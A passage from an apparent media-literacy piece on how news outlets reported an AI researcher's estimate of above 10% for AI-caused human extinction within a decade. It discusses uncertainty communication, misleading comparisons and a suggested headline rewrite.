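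Admitting how rough the figure is would probably not lose an article much of its readers' trust, so reporters have little reason to hide that "more than 10%" has no upper limit. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. They presented facts such as unemployment figures with a numerical range, with a verbal statement of uncertainty, or with neither. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. Those facts were measured quantities, which are much firmer than a forecast of extinction, so the effect on trust could differ for the 10% figure.

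Comparisons also affect how readers interpret a number. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Tom's Hardware joked that the risk was slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the play-offs. The Boeing comparison conveys how bad the outcome would be, and the football one shows that events with a 10% chance do happen. Both can make Hubinger's figure seem more reliable than it is, because engineers and bookmakers have long records to work from and there is no comparable record for human extinction from AI. Axios partly corrected this by explaining that, inside a laboratory, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

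### Rewriting a headline

Chen's headline was "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon". A more careful headline and opening, using only what a reporter could have known at the time, might read:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He did not explain how he reached the figure or give an upper limit. He called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. His post supported Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. Anthropic itself had not published a probability of extinction. The company was preparing to sell shares, and a warning like Hubinger's could attract investors or put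 them off. Researchers disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey, their median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, with no deadline. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs an AI company, has put the risk of extinction below 0.01%.

The new headline has 14 words instead of 10 because it correctly identifies the kind of speaker and the period, and includes the word "above". Before publishing, the reporter should also ask Hubinger whether he owns Anthropic shares, what his best single estimate is, and what would lower it. If he doesn't reply, the reporter can mention that in the article.
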